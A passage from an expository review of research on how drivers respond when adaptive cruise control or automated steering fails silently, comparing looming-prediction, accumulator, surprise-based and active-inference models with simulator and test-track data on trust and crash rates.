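### Predictions made before and after the fitting

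Before the experiment, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues needed a value for k that described drivers in a surprising emergency. A participant can be surprised only once, so no single study had enough first encounters at different levels of urgency. They therefore pooled the first braking events of 132 drivers from five earlier simulator studies and found that k = 2.7 explained 77% of the variation in the five average braking times. For the lower gain model they chose k = 1.1 because it gave braking times similar to those of the looming prediction model, so the size of the delay could not distinguish the two models.

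These predictions had the right pattern but were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The researchers then fitted the parameters to the third event of each drive, leaving out the sixth because the first failure had changed how drivers responded to the second.

| Model | k before the experiment | k after fitting | m | Noise (σ) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.025 | 0.16 | |
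| Looming prediction model | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 266.40 |
| Lower gain model | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 260.39 |

The looming prediction model came close to the drivers' average braking times when the ACC failed, even though all its values came from the drive with ordinary cruise control. But in the lower gain model, the researchers adjusted k until the model matched the ACC data, so a good match to the average is unsurprising.

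The last column compares the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by 2 points for each free parameter. Lower is better, and the lower gain model scores 6 points below the looming prediction model. By the usual conversion, the looming prediction model is about a twentieth as likely as the lower gain model to be the better of the two.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, who include Engström and Markkula, still find the looming prediction model's success more striking. One of their reasons is that refitting k makes the lower gain model more flexible, but AIC already penalises this flexibility, so it is not a further reason to discount the score. A more persuasive reason is that the lower gain model's advantage seems to come from how much braking times varied. They varied more with ACC than with ordinary cruise control, and both models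 underpredicted this variation, the looming prediction model by more.

A rough calculation shows why. By the time the driver brakes with ACC, random noise has typically pushed A up or down by about 0.3. In the looming prediction model, A is then rising by about 0.9 per second, so the noise shifts braking by roughly a third of a second, about as much as with ordinary cruise control. In the lower gain model, A rises by about 0.65 per second, so the same noise shifts braking by half a second. Braking times vary more in the lower gain model because A accumulates slowly, and slow accumulation from any other cause would have the same effect.

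Differences in what drivers expect would also produce a wide spread of braking times. In the worked example, a sceptic who expects no help from the ACC brakes after 2.7 seconds, and someone who trusts it completely brakes after 3.9. Real drivers probably fall somewhere between the two. Some participants braked even when the ACC was handling the situation, which suggests that not all of them trusted it. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect knowledge of the ACC may have put the looming prediction model at a disadvantage. A natural next step would be to let the expectation vary between drivers, but this would add at least one parameter, which AIC would also penalise.

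The spread matters because such models are mainly used in computer simulations to estimate how many crashes a system would prevent or cause. The experiment was part of a Swedish research project whose industrial partners already use its driver models to develop assistance systems, according to the final report by Bärgman, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, *Quantitative Driver Behavior Modelling for Active Safety Assessment Expansion (QUADRAE)*. A model that needs no data on ACC failures is convenient because such data are scarce. But the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, so a model that predicts the average correctly but makes the spread too narrow could underestimate the number of crashes.

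### What the drivers reported

After the second drive, the researchers asked the 49 participants what had first alerted them to a failure. Twenty-seven said the ACC had not handled the situation as they expected, typically because it had not started to brake. Another 12 said they had come too close to the van or approached it too fast. Nine had not noticed any failure, and one described a failure that had not happened.

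Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues see these answers as support for the looming prediction model, because the ACC seems to have violated most drivers' expectations. The answers show that many drivers had learned what the ACC was supposed to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what made anyone brake, since a drowsy driver could also realise, a little late, that the car was not slowing down. The question also presupposed a failure, and drivers answered it at the end of the session, after two failures and with time to work out what had gone wrong. One of the 27 recalled that the system had tried to brake, although it had done nothing.

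The nine who noticed no failure suggest that a driver may brake because the van is too close without ever asking why the ACC did not prevent this. In the accumulator model, the van's closeness is enough to trigger braking, and the model does not represent a belief about whether the ACC works.

Some drivers also mentioned the lack of deceleration, a cue that neither model includes. One had not felt or heard the car slow down. For someone used to ACC, not feeling the car slow down is also a prediction error, and it could occur while the looming still looks almost normal. Including it would make the looming prediction model brake sooner, so the model's good match to the averages may depend partly on leaving it out.

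### What gain could mean

The lower-gain model fits the data well, but Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did not measure alertness. They also doubt that the drivers used the ACC long enough to become less alert. The first failure came at the third event of a 25-minute drive. If the drivers were not yet drowsy, a low k must represent something other than reduced alertness.

With ordinary cruise control, the refitted value of k was 4.8, up from 2.7 in the earlier studies. The researchers suggest that k rose mainly because these drivers met a braking van repeatedly, whereas the earlier drivers faced one surprising event. The earlier studies also used a different scenario and harder braking. If repetition explains the rise, k reflects expectancy as well as alertness, and its drop to 1.6 with ACC could mean that drivers did not expect to have to brake themselves.

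Bontje and colleagues explain why this is hard to resolve from braking times alone. In a model with one threshold, an expectation might move the starting point closer to the threshold, lower the threshold or change how fast evidence builds up. The first two have the same effect on timing, so timing data cannot separate them. The third can also be hard to distinguish. In the simplified calculation, a gain of 1.6 with a threshold of 1 gives the same braking time as a gain of 4.8 with a threshold of 3. An alert driver who needs three times as much evidence before overriding an ACC she trusts would therefore also brake after 4.3 seconds.

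This is very close to the trusting Anna who is slow to change her mind. Predictive processing is therefore compatible with both models. The AIC result counts against a version of it in which trust changes only the looming that drivers predict, but not against one in which trust also reduces the weight of the error. Litwin and Miłkowski object to this kind of flexibility.

### Order, practice and gaze

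Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had everyone drive with ordinary cruise control first so that the ACC failures would not affect this comparison drive. By the time the ACC first failed, each driver had already seen the van brake eight times and had stopped the car themselves six of those times. The van also braked only where the road narrowed to one lane, so drivers could learn where to expect it. The researchers conclude that their models may underestimate the delay that ACC causes. Someone who has used ACC for months without a failure would be less prepared.

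The fixed order could also have exaggerated the delay if drivers were more tired or bored by the second half of the session. Tiredness or boredom seems unlikely to explain an effect this large, but could have contributed to it. Half the drivers could have started with ACC, but that would have made them wary in the drive with ordinary cruise control. Using two separate groups would have avoided both problems but required more participants, so the researchers tested everyone in both conditions.

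Drivers' short exposure to the ACC is a problem for both models. The lower gain model requires drivers to become tired of monitoring, and the looming prediction model requires them to learn exactly how the van looms when the ACC brakes, but they had little time for either. They had read a manual, received some guided training and then seen the ACC handle two events. That is enough to learn that it brakes, but probably not to predict its braking to within a few metres. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues call for studies of failures after long-term use, especially in ordinary traffic.

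Both models assume that the driver perceives the looming from the start, so neither covers drivers who look away, and the paper reports no eye-movement data. If drivers glanced away more often with ACC than with ordinary cruise control, some of them would have started accumulating evidence later. Braking would then be later on average and more variable, as the experiment found. Earlier studies also found that the deceleration of a working ACC draws drivers' eyes back to the road, a cue that is missing in a silent failure.

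## Later models: accumulated surprise, steering failures and replanning

The looming prediction model works only when a vehicle ahead slows down, because its simulated driver predicts only inverse tau. A car cutting in from the next lane hardly looms at first, and a steering failure can take a car off an empty road without anything looming. To cover such cases, researchers have replaced looming prediction error with more general measures of surprise.

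### When the clock starts

Response time is measured from a starting point, and real traffic often lacks an obvious one. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, give the example of a driver on a main road who sees another car approaching a junction from the side. The other car should give way but keeps going at a constant speed. It was in view all along, so the hazard did not appear at any particular moment. The brake lights of a car ahead come on at a definite moment, but a driver approaching a red light expects them and has no reason to respond quickly.

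Engström and colleagues propose measuring response time from the moment evidence first contradicts what the road user expected. At the junction, that is when the other car can no longer stop comfortably. For the driver behind the truck that was leaving the road, it is when the truck stops, however much it loomed before. The driver's belief then shifts as evidence comes in, and the driver brakes or swerves once it has shifted far enough. A "belief" here is a probability distribution and need not involve conscious thought. The response time is the time this updating takes, so it is short if the evidence arrives quickly.

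To test this on recordings of real driving, the researchers marked two moments in each event. T1 is the first surprising evidence. T2 is when the conflict has become unmistakable, which for rear-end conflicts they took to be when the image of the vehicle ahead grows by 0.05 radians per second. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time. They examined 60 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of over 3,000 people, and kept 36 in which an unimpaired driver had their eyes on the road and responded. The best straight line through these events was, in seconds,

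response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

By this formula, Green's 1.25 seconds for brake lights is right only when the ramp-up time is about 1.3 seconds.

The fit is modest, since the correlation of 0.55 means that ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation between individual responses. The formula also explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies, compared with 73% for the looming model that Markkula and colleagues had tried on the same studies. The formula's largest error was for a study in which drivers took 3.16 seconds to respond and it predicted 2.36. The ramp-up time in that study was 3.6 seconds, well beyond the longest in the recordings, 2.2 seconds. The framework is therefore no better than looming at predicting responses to a braking vehicle. Its advantage is that researchers can apply it to other conflicts, but this test included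 only rear-end ones.

The expectations in the test also came from the researchers. Two annotators used written rules to judge when the other vehicle in each video first did something surprising. The drivers' own expectations are unknown.

Although Engström and colleagues did not apply the formula to ACC, it is easy to work out what it would imply. If T1 and T2 are both measured from the moment the van brakes, then

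braking time = T1 + 0.63 + 0.47 × (T2 − T1) = 0.63 + 0.53 × T1 + 0.47 × T2

In the earlier example, Anna was 69.4 metres behind a van that braked at 3.5 m/s². If the van is 2 metres wide, T2 is 5.0 seconds. With ordinary cruise control, the van's braking is surprising at once, so T1 is zero and Anna brakes after 3.0 seconds. With ACC, the first two seconds look almost normal, because by the end of them the gap is only 1.6 metres shorter than it would be if the system were working. If T1 is set to 2 seconds, Anna brakes after 4.0 seconds. This is about a second later than with ordinary cruise control, close to the 1.2-second delay in the looming prediction model. However, the 2 seconds is a guess, and each second of error in it changes the braking time by half a second.

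### Four measures of surprise

Computers can do the annotators' job if they have a model of normal traffic. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) used a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where each vehicle would be over the next few seconds. The network outputs a probability distribution over positions, which stands in for a road user's expectations. They then measured surprise in four ways.

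Two of the measures compare an outcome x with the probability P(x) that the earlier prediction gave it. One is surprisal, −log P(x), which is the surprise defined earlier. The other is new, and is zero whenever the most likely outcome occurs:

residual information = log (P(most likely outcome) / P(x))

The other two compare an old prediction with a newer one about the same future moment:

Bayesian surprise = sum over all outcomes of P_new(x) · log (P_new(x) / P_old(x))

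antithesis = the same sum, but only over outcomes that were unexpected and have become more likely

An outcome counts as unexpected if its surprisal under the old prediction is above that prediction's average surprisal. Antithesis, which is also new, excludes evidence that only confirms what the observer already thought or settles which of several ordinary things will happen, such as whether a car with its indicator on will change lanes.

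Suppose, with invented numbers, that the van ahead of Anna slows down. She thinks her ACC has a 90% chance of braking normally, a 9% chance of braking weakly and a 1% chance of not braking. For the last two measures, a reassuring glimpse of the van changes these chances to 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and an alarming one changes them to 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Measure (bits) | ACC brakes normally, or reassuring glimpse | ACC does not brake, or alarming glimpse |
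|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 6.64 |
| Residual information | 0 | 6.49 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Antithesis | 0 | 1.39 |

The small numbers in the first column matter if surprise accumulates. A driver who added up 0.15 bits at every moment of normal driving would eventually brake for no reason, unless the total decayed over time. Surprisal has another drawback with continuous quantities such as position, because its value depends on how finely the researcher divides up the road. Halving the width of the divisions adds about one bit to surprisal, but residual information is a ratio, so the width cancels out.

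Measures that compare two predictions can also detect a surprising action sooner. When a car brakes hard, its predicted position two seconds from now changes at once, while its current position is still normal.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied all four measures to two events recorded by driverless cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly while turning right. Surprisal stayed above zero when nothing unusual was happening, and antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise. The measures can therefore be calculated from real traffic data, but the researchers chose the events as illustrations and did not test whether any driver was surprised.

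Engström and colleagues had already put surprisal into an accumulator, replacing the error in looming:

dA/dt = k · s(t) + λA + noise

Here s(t) is the surprisal of the other vehicle's sideways position under a prediction made one second earlier. The λ term lets old evidence fade, and the driver responds when A reaches 1. They demonstrated the model on a single simulated cut-in.

The choice of measure affects what such a model predicts about trust. In the earlier example, a 3-unit shortfall in braking had higher surprisal for the trusting Anna than for the sceptic, but lower Bayesian surprise (0.6 bits against 1.8). Dinparastdjadid and colleagues state that a deviation from a more precise belief is more surprising on all their measures. That holds if the evidence is conclusive, but in this example it fails for Bayesian surprise. A model that accumulates Bayesian surprise can therefore predict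 that trust delays the response, whereas one that accumulates surprisal predicts that trust speeds up the response to a clear failure. Engström and colleagues allow either measure, so the framework makes no firm prediction about trust until researchers choose one.

### Replanning to avoid a collision

The accumulator models described so far predict when a driver acts but not what the driver does. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues built a simulated driver who can brake, steer or do both, and can change course partway through. Active inference is a version of predictive processing in which people choose the actions they expect to lead to the least surprise.

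The simulated driver goes through four steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. The driver estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size and growth of its image.
2. The driver imagines 75 possible paths for that vehicle over the next six seconds, favouring those in which it follows the rules of the road. Once it has visibly broken a rule, the driver stops relying on that rule.
3. The driver checks how the current plan would turn out. The worse it looks, the more surprise is added to a running total.
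4. If the total is below a threshold of 1, the driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step. Otherwise, the driver makes a new plan.

If each step adds 0.1, the driver replans after two seconds. If each step adds 0.5, replanning takes 0.4 seconds.

The new plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, G, among those the driver considers:

G = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value), summed over the next six seconds

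Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences. It is the average of ln p(o), where p(o) is high for observations the driver prefers, such as keeping to the lane at the desired speed, and extremely low for a collision. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn, meaning how far the expected observations would change the driver's beliefs. If braking had a pragmatic value of −20 and an epistemic value of 1, its G would be 19. If swerving had values of −35 and 4, its G would be 31, so the driver would brake because braking has the lower G.

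In this model, "surprise" is the gap between the best possible pragmatic value and that of the current plan, so a crash that the driver clearly foresees counts as very surprising. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues left open how to handle events that are improbable but give no reason to brake, such as a car stopping suddenly on a parallel road. Here, such an event adds no surprise because it does not threaten the plan. The accumulated quantity therefore differs from the one in the original driving account, which was the mismatch between expected and actual input.

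In one run, the simulated driver was following another car at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind, when that car braked. The driver's response took 1.4 seconds: 0.6 for the looming to become noticeable, another 0.6 for surprise to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move the foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations. In one, a vehicle ahead braked, and they ran 896 simulations with different speeds and gaps. Like human drivers, the model responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder in more urgent situations. They compared these simulations with trend lines from earlier research, so they could not check individual responses.

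The second situation came from a simulator study in *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025). An oncoming car steered into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with 21 or 22 people in each group. Most people escaped towards the opposite lane when the angle was steep and towards the verge when it was shallow, but most crashed at the medium angle. The time available was the same at all three angles, but at the medium angle it was hard to tell where the other car would go. The model's runs ended in a crash 82% of the time at the medium angle and 6% at the shallow one. The model matched the typical response times of around 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, but did not reproduce people's earlier steering at shallower angles.

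The third situation is the strongest test because the researchers had not used it to adjust the model. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right into the participant's path without giving way, either from a standstill or without stopping first. The model usually avoided the car that pulled out from a standstill and often hit the one that didn't stop, as people did. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. About a tenth of the participants hit the car that didn't stop and showed no noticeable reaction, which the model cannot explain.

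The model's response times varied less than people's in the last two situations, a weakness shared by both models of ACC failures. Schumann and colleagues attribute the low variation to giving every simulated driver the same parameters. They also tuned 13 parameters by hand, so the good match in the first two situations is weaker evidence than it looks.

The researchers removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. Without accumulation, the simulated driver responded much too quickly in all three situations. Without the expectation that others follow the rules, the driver reacted sooner at the junction and avoided nearly every crash. This supports the idea that a reasonable expectation can delay a driver who is looking at the danger. With the oncoming car, however, removing the expectation slightly slowed the response, because the simulated driver then often predicted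 that the other car would leave the road before reaching them.

Removing epistemic value made almost no difference. Schumann and colleagues accept that without it, the model resembles an established engineering method for planning ahead under uncertainty. They keep it because it matters when drivers can act to learn more, such as by looking around an obstacle. The good fit therefore supports the roles of accumulation and expectations about other drivers, but it provides little evidence about whether people minimise free energy, because a theory without that principle could use the same parts.

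### From driving to supervising

Much of this work comes from Waymo, a company that develops driverless cars. It employed everyone who worked on the response-timing framework and the surprise measures, and four of the seven researchers behind the active inference model. Two of them, Johnson and Engström, also worked on the study with the oncoming car. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues declare that patents filed by Waymo may cover their ideas. Such models are useful to Waymo because it can judge its own cars against a simulated attentive driver. Independent tests are therefore especially valuable. The junction data came from a separate study, but Schumann and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

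This purpose also limits how well the models apply to silent failures, because they describe people who are driving. The active inference model would need at least three additions to describe Anna supervising her ACC.

Anna's generative model would have to include her own car. At present, the simulated driver predicts what other vehicles will do but knows exactly what their own car will do, because the driver controls it. Anna may plan to leave the pedals alone and let the ACC brake. As long as she predicts that it will brake, she expects no collision and little surprise accumulates. This would produce the same kind of delay as the looming prediction model, but researchers would have to specify how quickly evidence of a failure changes her prediction.

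The model would also have to simulate where she looks. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, by Engström, Wei and colleagues, presents an earlier active inference model of drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task. Glances at the road have epistemic value in that model, so epistemic value might matter much more for a supervisor than it did in the three emergencies.

Finally, the simulated driver takes 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other, but a driver supervising automation may have both feet on the floor and no hands on the wheel. Schumann and colleagues cite one earlier active inference model of responses to automation failures, but note that it predicts only response times.

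### Steering that fails without warning

Errors by automated steering look different to the driver from a failure to brake. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2020) examined steering errors in a driving simulator. In earlier laboratory studies that the paper cites, people typically responded within one or two seconds if the need to steer was obvious and urgent, although their steering could take much longer to settle.

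In each 15-second trial, the automation drove the car along a short straight and into a bend with a radius of 80 metres. At some point it began to turn slightly too much or too little, as a real system might if it followed the wrong line on the road. No alarm sounded. The participants had been told to keep the car within the road edges, and could take over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

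Mole and colleagues graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. The failures ranged from ones that needed a rapid response to ones so mild that they hardly mattered. They repeated four levels of severity six times each, and mixed in 24 other failures so that participants could not just learn those four levels.

This measure of severity hides how little there is to see at first. A constant error in the rate of turning makes the car's direction drift steadily, so its distance from the intended path grows roughly with the square of time:

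sideways error ≈ ½ × speed × error in turning rate × time²

One of the repeated failures would have taken the car off the road after 4.7 seconds. After two seconds, it had moved the car only about 18% of the way from its intended path to the edge. The evidence of a steering failure is faint at first and then grows quickly, as it does with looming.

In some blocks, participants also did a memory task. They listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard either of two target letters, and reported at the end how often each had occurred. The task added mental load without taking their eyes off the road, which helps separate the effects of mental load from those of looking away.

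The severity of the failure and the memory task systematically affected how quickly people took over, how much their timing varied and how they corrected the steering. As with braking, silent failures have no single takeover time. Mole and colleagues described the times with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects of severity and the memory task along with variation between people and within each person's responses. In simulations of plausible failures on real roads, the model predicted that many would end unsafely.

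This model handles variation in response times better than the accumulators do, and that variation determines how many cars leave the road. But it describes response times without explaining how people produce them, so its success does not favour mistaken expectations over low alertness as an explanation. Mole and colleagues point out that nobody had yet used either prediction or accumulation to model steering responses to silent failures. A popular model of manual steering, in which drivers aim using one near point and one far point on the road, could reproduce the car's path after such a failure but not how the driver turned the wheel.

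The experiment also gave participants little reason to trust the automation. Every 15-second trial contained an error, so participants soon knew to watch for one. Their response times therefore show how quickly people can respond when they expect an error. Someone whose steering assistant has worked for months might respond later, as an expectancy theory would predict, but the experiment did not test this.

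### A takeover model without expectations

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, instead explain poor control after a handover through bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and mental capacity. Their simulated driver learns by trial and error to drive well, but has three handicaps.

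The first is noisy perception. The driver's error in judging the distance to another vehicle grows with that distance, up to a limit at 150 metres. The second is an aversion to looming, which lowers the driver's reward by

c × tanh(inverse tau)

where c is the strength of the aversion and tanh is a function that rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off. With five seconds to collision, the penalty is 0.20c; with one second, it is 0.76c. The third handicap is a delay between deciding on an action and carrying it out.

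While a person drives, the model keeps adjusting its estimates of these handicaps to match how they steer and use the pedals. Sun and colleagues tested it with 41 people in a real vehicle linked to simulated traffic. The adaptive model identified more of the hazardous takeovers than models that did not adapt, and did so earlier. Its estimates also rose and fell with measurements of the drivers' eyes.

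The model does not represent what the driver expected the automation to do. The simulated driver combines new glimpses of another vehicle with earlier ones, but the resulting expectation is about distance. If Anna were slow to brake because she was still counting on the ACC, the model could match her behaviour only by giving her noisier perception, a weaker aversion to looming or a longer delay. The eye measurements suggest that the estimates reflect real changes in the driver, but they do not rule out expectancy as one of the causes.

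Still, the model is only a partial rival to predictive processing, since it starts when the driver takes control. The ACC accumulators cover the time before that, when the driver does not yet know that anything is wrong. A complete account of a silent failure needs both parts, and whatever best explains a late response may not best explain clumsy steering afterwards.

### How well accumulation models have been tested

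Both the ACC models and the active inference model depend on evidence accumulation. Most of the publications Bontje and colleagues reviewed did not test their models on new data, so the junction test of the active inference model is a stricter check than usual.

Researchers also have not settled on one version of accumulation. At least seven of the models let old evidence leak away. Some lower the threshold over time, which is one way to represent growing urgency, but the evidence is mixed on whether this improves the fit.

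Most of the publications that estimated parameters also pooled all their participants. Pooling is a particular problem for theories of expectancy. A model fitted to an equal mix of the sceptics and fully trusting drivers in the worked example would describe a driver who brakes after about 3.3 seconds, although nobody in the group does. Bontje and colleagues recommend estimating parameters for each participant or using hierarchical models like the one Mole and colleagues applied to steering.

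The review left out takeovers from automation, so evidence on whether the same models work for supervisors has to come from the much smaller set of experiments in which the automation fails.

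## A stationary car revealed on a test track: crashes with eyes on the road

In a set of experiments, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) recorded where 106 people looked while supervising a real car on a Swedish test track. The car drove almost faultlessly for half an hour and then met an obstacle. Getting people to watch the road should prevent crashes if they respond late only because they look away, but some should still crash while watching if they respond late because they expect the car to act.

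### The drive and the obstacle

The test car, a Volvo XC90, steered itself and kept a constant gap to another car, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a filled garbage bag. An attentive driver could glimpse the object from a bend about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead then blocked the view until it swerved, which left the object in full view for only about 2.5 seconds.

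In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the dummy. Only one of the 30 drivers had started steering by then. In the other two experiments, the car did not react to the object and gave no warning.

| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | None | Dummy car | 30 | Car braked itself |
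| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | Class with videos | Eyes on road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | Class with videos | Eyes on road | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | Class with videos | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | Class with videos | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the last two experiments further in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They distinguish this event from a silent failure in the strict sense. The instructions had warned drivers about the system's limitations, so the car was working as designed. But a driver who still expects the car to avoid the bag is in much the same position as Anna when her ACC fails.

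### What reminders and instructions changed

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one driver gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. One was asleep when the dummy car appeared.

In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a dashboard message after any glance away of more than 3.4 seconds. With these reminders, no driver looked away for longer than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers who received reminders in the second and third experiments had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first. Of the 30 drivers reminded to hold the wheel, 28 had their hands on it as they approached the object.

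The instructions also became more explicit. The manual in the second experiment told drivers to supervise continuously, as they would in normal driving. In the third, drivers took a half-hour class, usually between a day and two weeks beforehand. One of its videos covered this situation, in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer around it.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Victor and colleagues conclude that neither reminders nor explicit instructions were enough to prevent crashes. The instructions may still have prevented some, but there was no comparison group that faced an object the car ignored without having received them. The groups were also small, and the lowest and highest crash rates in the third experiment, 20% and 33%, differ by only two drivers.

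Experiencing an earlier failure did not prevent every crash either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. In the simulator study of ACC, by contrast, drivers braked sooner at the second failure. One difference is that the drifting car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have given drivers who waited more reason to wait the next time.

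### When the drivers reacted

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to find when each of the 76 drivers first looked surprised, took hold of the wheel and began to steer or brake. All 55 drivers who avoided the object were steering at least a second before they reached it. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked. The drivers who crashed also tended to look surprised later than those who avoided the object.

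All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. In the third experiment, however, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Across both experiments, 10 of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object until the car ahead swerved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it when it first came into view. Keeping their eyes on the road was therefore not enough to prevent a crash, but looking away, or looking without noticing, probably contributed to some of these crashes.

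*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they paid little attention to the road ahead, if their gaze was unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or if they were slow to look up after a reminder.

The slow responses to reminders suggest low alertness more than a mistaken expectation, because looking up was always the driver's task. However, a driver who trusts the car may also see less reason to obey. Only 2 of the 76 drivers reported severe sleepiness, so it cannot explain most of the crashes, but a milder loss of alertness might.

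### Trust and stated expectations

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues then compared drivers with high and low trust, leaving out four whose ratings were in the middle.

| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
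|---|---|---|
| Median time before the object: visible surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Median time before the object: hands on wheel, if not there already | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Median time before the object: steering begins | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 21 |

The two groups looked surprised at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers took hold of the wheel and steered significantly later. This is the study's best evidence that something other than late noticing delayed them. It fits the trusting Anna, who can be surprised and still be slow to change her mind. But the measure of surprise is rough because it depends on one person's reading of faces and movements.

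Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the object, so high trust was not enough to cause a crash. Those who avoided it tended to look surprised earlier than those who crashed, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028, threshold .01). Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed had stopped predicting looming from moment to moment and had to start again when the object appeared. In Engström and colleagues' terms, these drivers were out of the operational loop.

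The drivers' explanations mostly support the expectancy account. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the crashers said they had expected the automation to act. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 crashers said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

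Drivers gave all these answers and trust ratings after the event, when they knew the outcome. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car, while one who steered around it may conclude from doing so that they did not trust the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of cause. Three drivers who crashed also said they had realised early on that they had to intervene, which a mistaken expectation cannot easily explain.

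### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel should help if the main delay is the time they need to reach for it. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. Drivers with the requirement began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. This difference was not significant (p = .53).

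Pipkorn and colleagues limit this conclusion to stationary objects in the lane. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues, in which drivers who had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to look at the road were better at catching a silent drift out of the lane.

### How late a wrong prediction could make a driver

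Neither study measured prediction error, but the looming prediction model can show whether a wrong prediction would cause a long enough delay. The following calculation, which is not from either study, uses the gain of 4.8 fitted to drivers with ordinary cruise control and again leaves out noise and other evidence.

At 70 km/h, the object is 48.6 metres away when it comes into full view, 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who expects no help starts accumulating evidence at once and responds 2.0 seconds before impact, when the gap has shrunk to 81% of that distance.

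Suppose another driver expects the car to brake as it did in the first experiment, at 5.5 m/s² from two seconds before impact. Nothing contradicts this prediction until the braking should begin. One second before impact, the car is 19.4 metres from the object instead of the 22.2 metres the driver expected. The evidence reaches the threshold only 0.8 seconds before impact, after all the successful drivers had begun steering.

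The measured medians were 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers and 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers, so the calculated delay is about the right size. Some of this agreement may be luck. The gain comes from braking in a simulator, and the drivers in the later experiments had not seen this car brake for a stationary object. The calculation also ignores that drivers felt no deceleration, which would have been an early clue for anyone who knew when the car should start braking. Many drivers may have had only a vague idea that the car would do something, which would have made it hard to tell when waiting had become dangerous.

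### Unclear responsibility or slow steering

Victor and colleagues describe the drivers as paying attention but predicting incorrectly, though they acknowledge that the predictive processing explanation still needs testing. Their interviews also suggest confusion about who was supposed to act. Some crashers in the second experiment were unsure what supervising required of them, and two of the five said they had actively decided not to intervene. In some answers, drivers mentioned that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not be dangerous.

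The setting may have encouraged such thoughts. The participants were all Volvo employees driving a Volvo, and two researchers rode with them, one as a backup safety driver. Participants could have expected the researchers to prevent real harm, whatever they thought of the automation. Participants in the third experiment took a class that made clear the driver was responsible, yet 27% still crashed, compared with 31% in the second experiment. Missing information is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A driver can remember the rule and still not feel responsible with a safety driver in the back.

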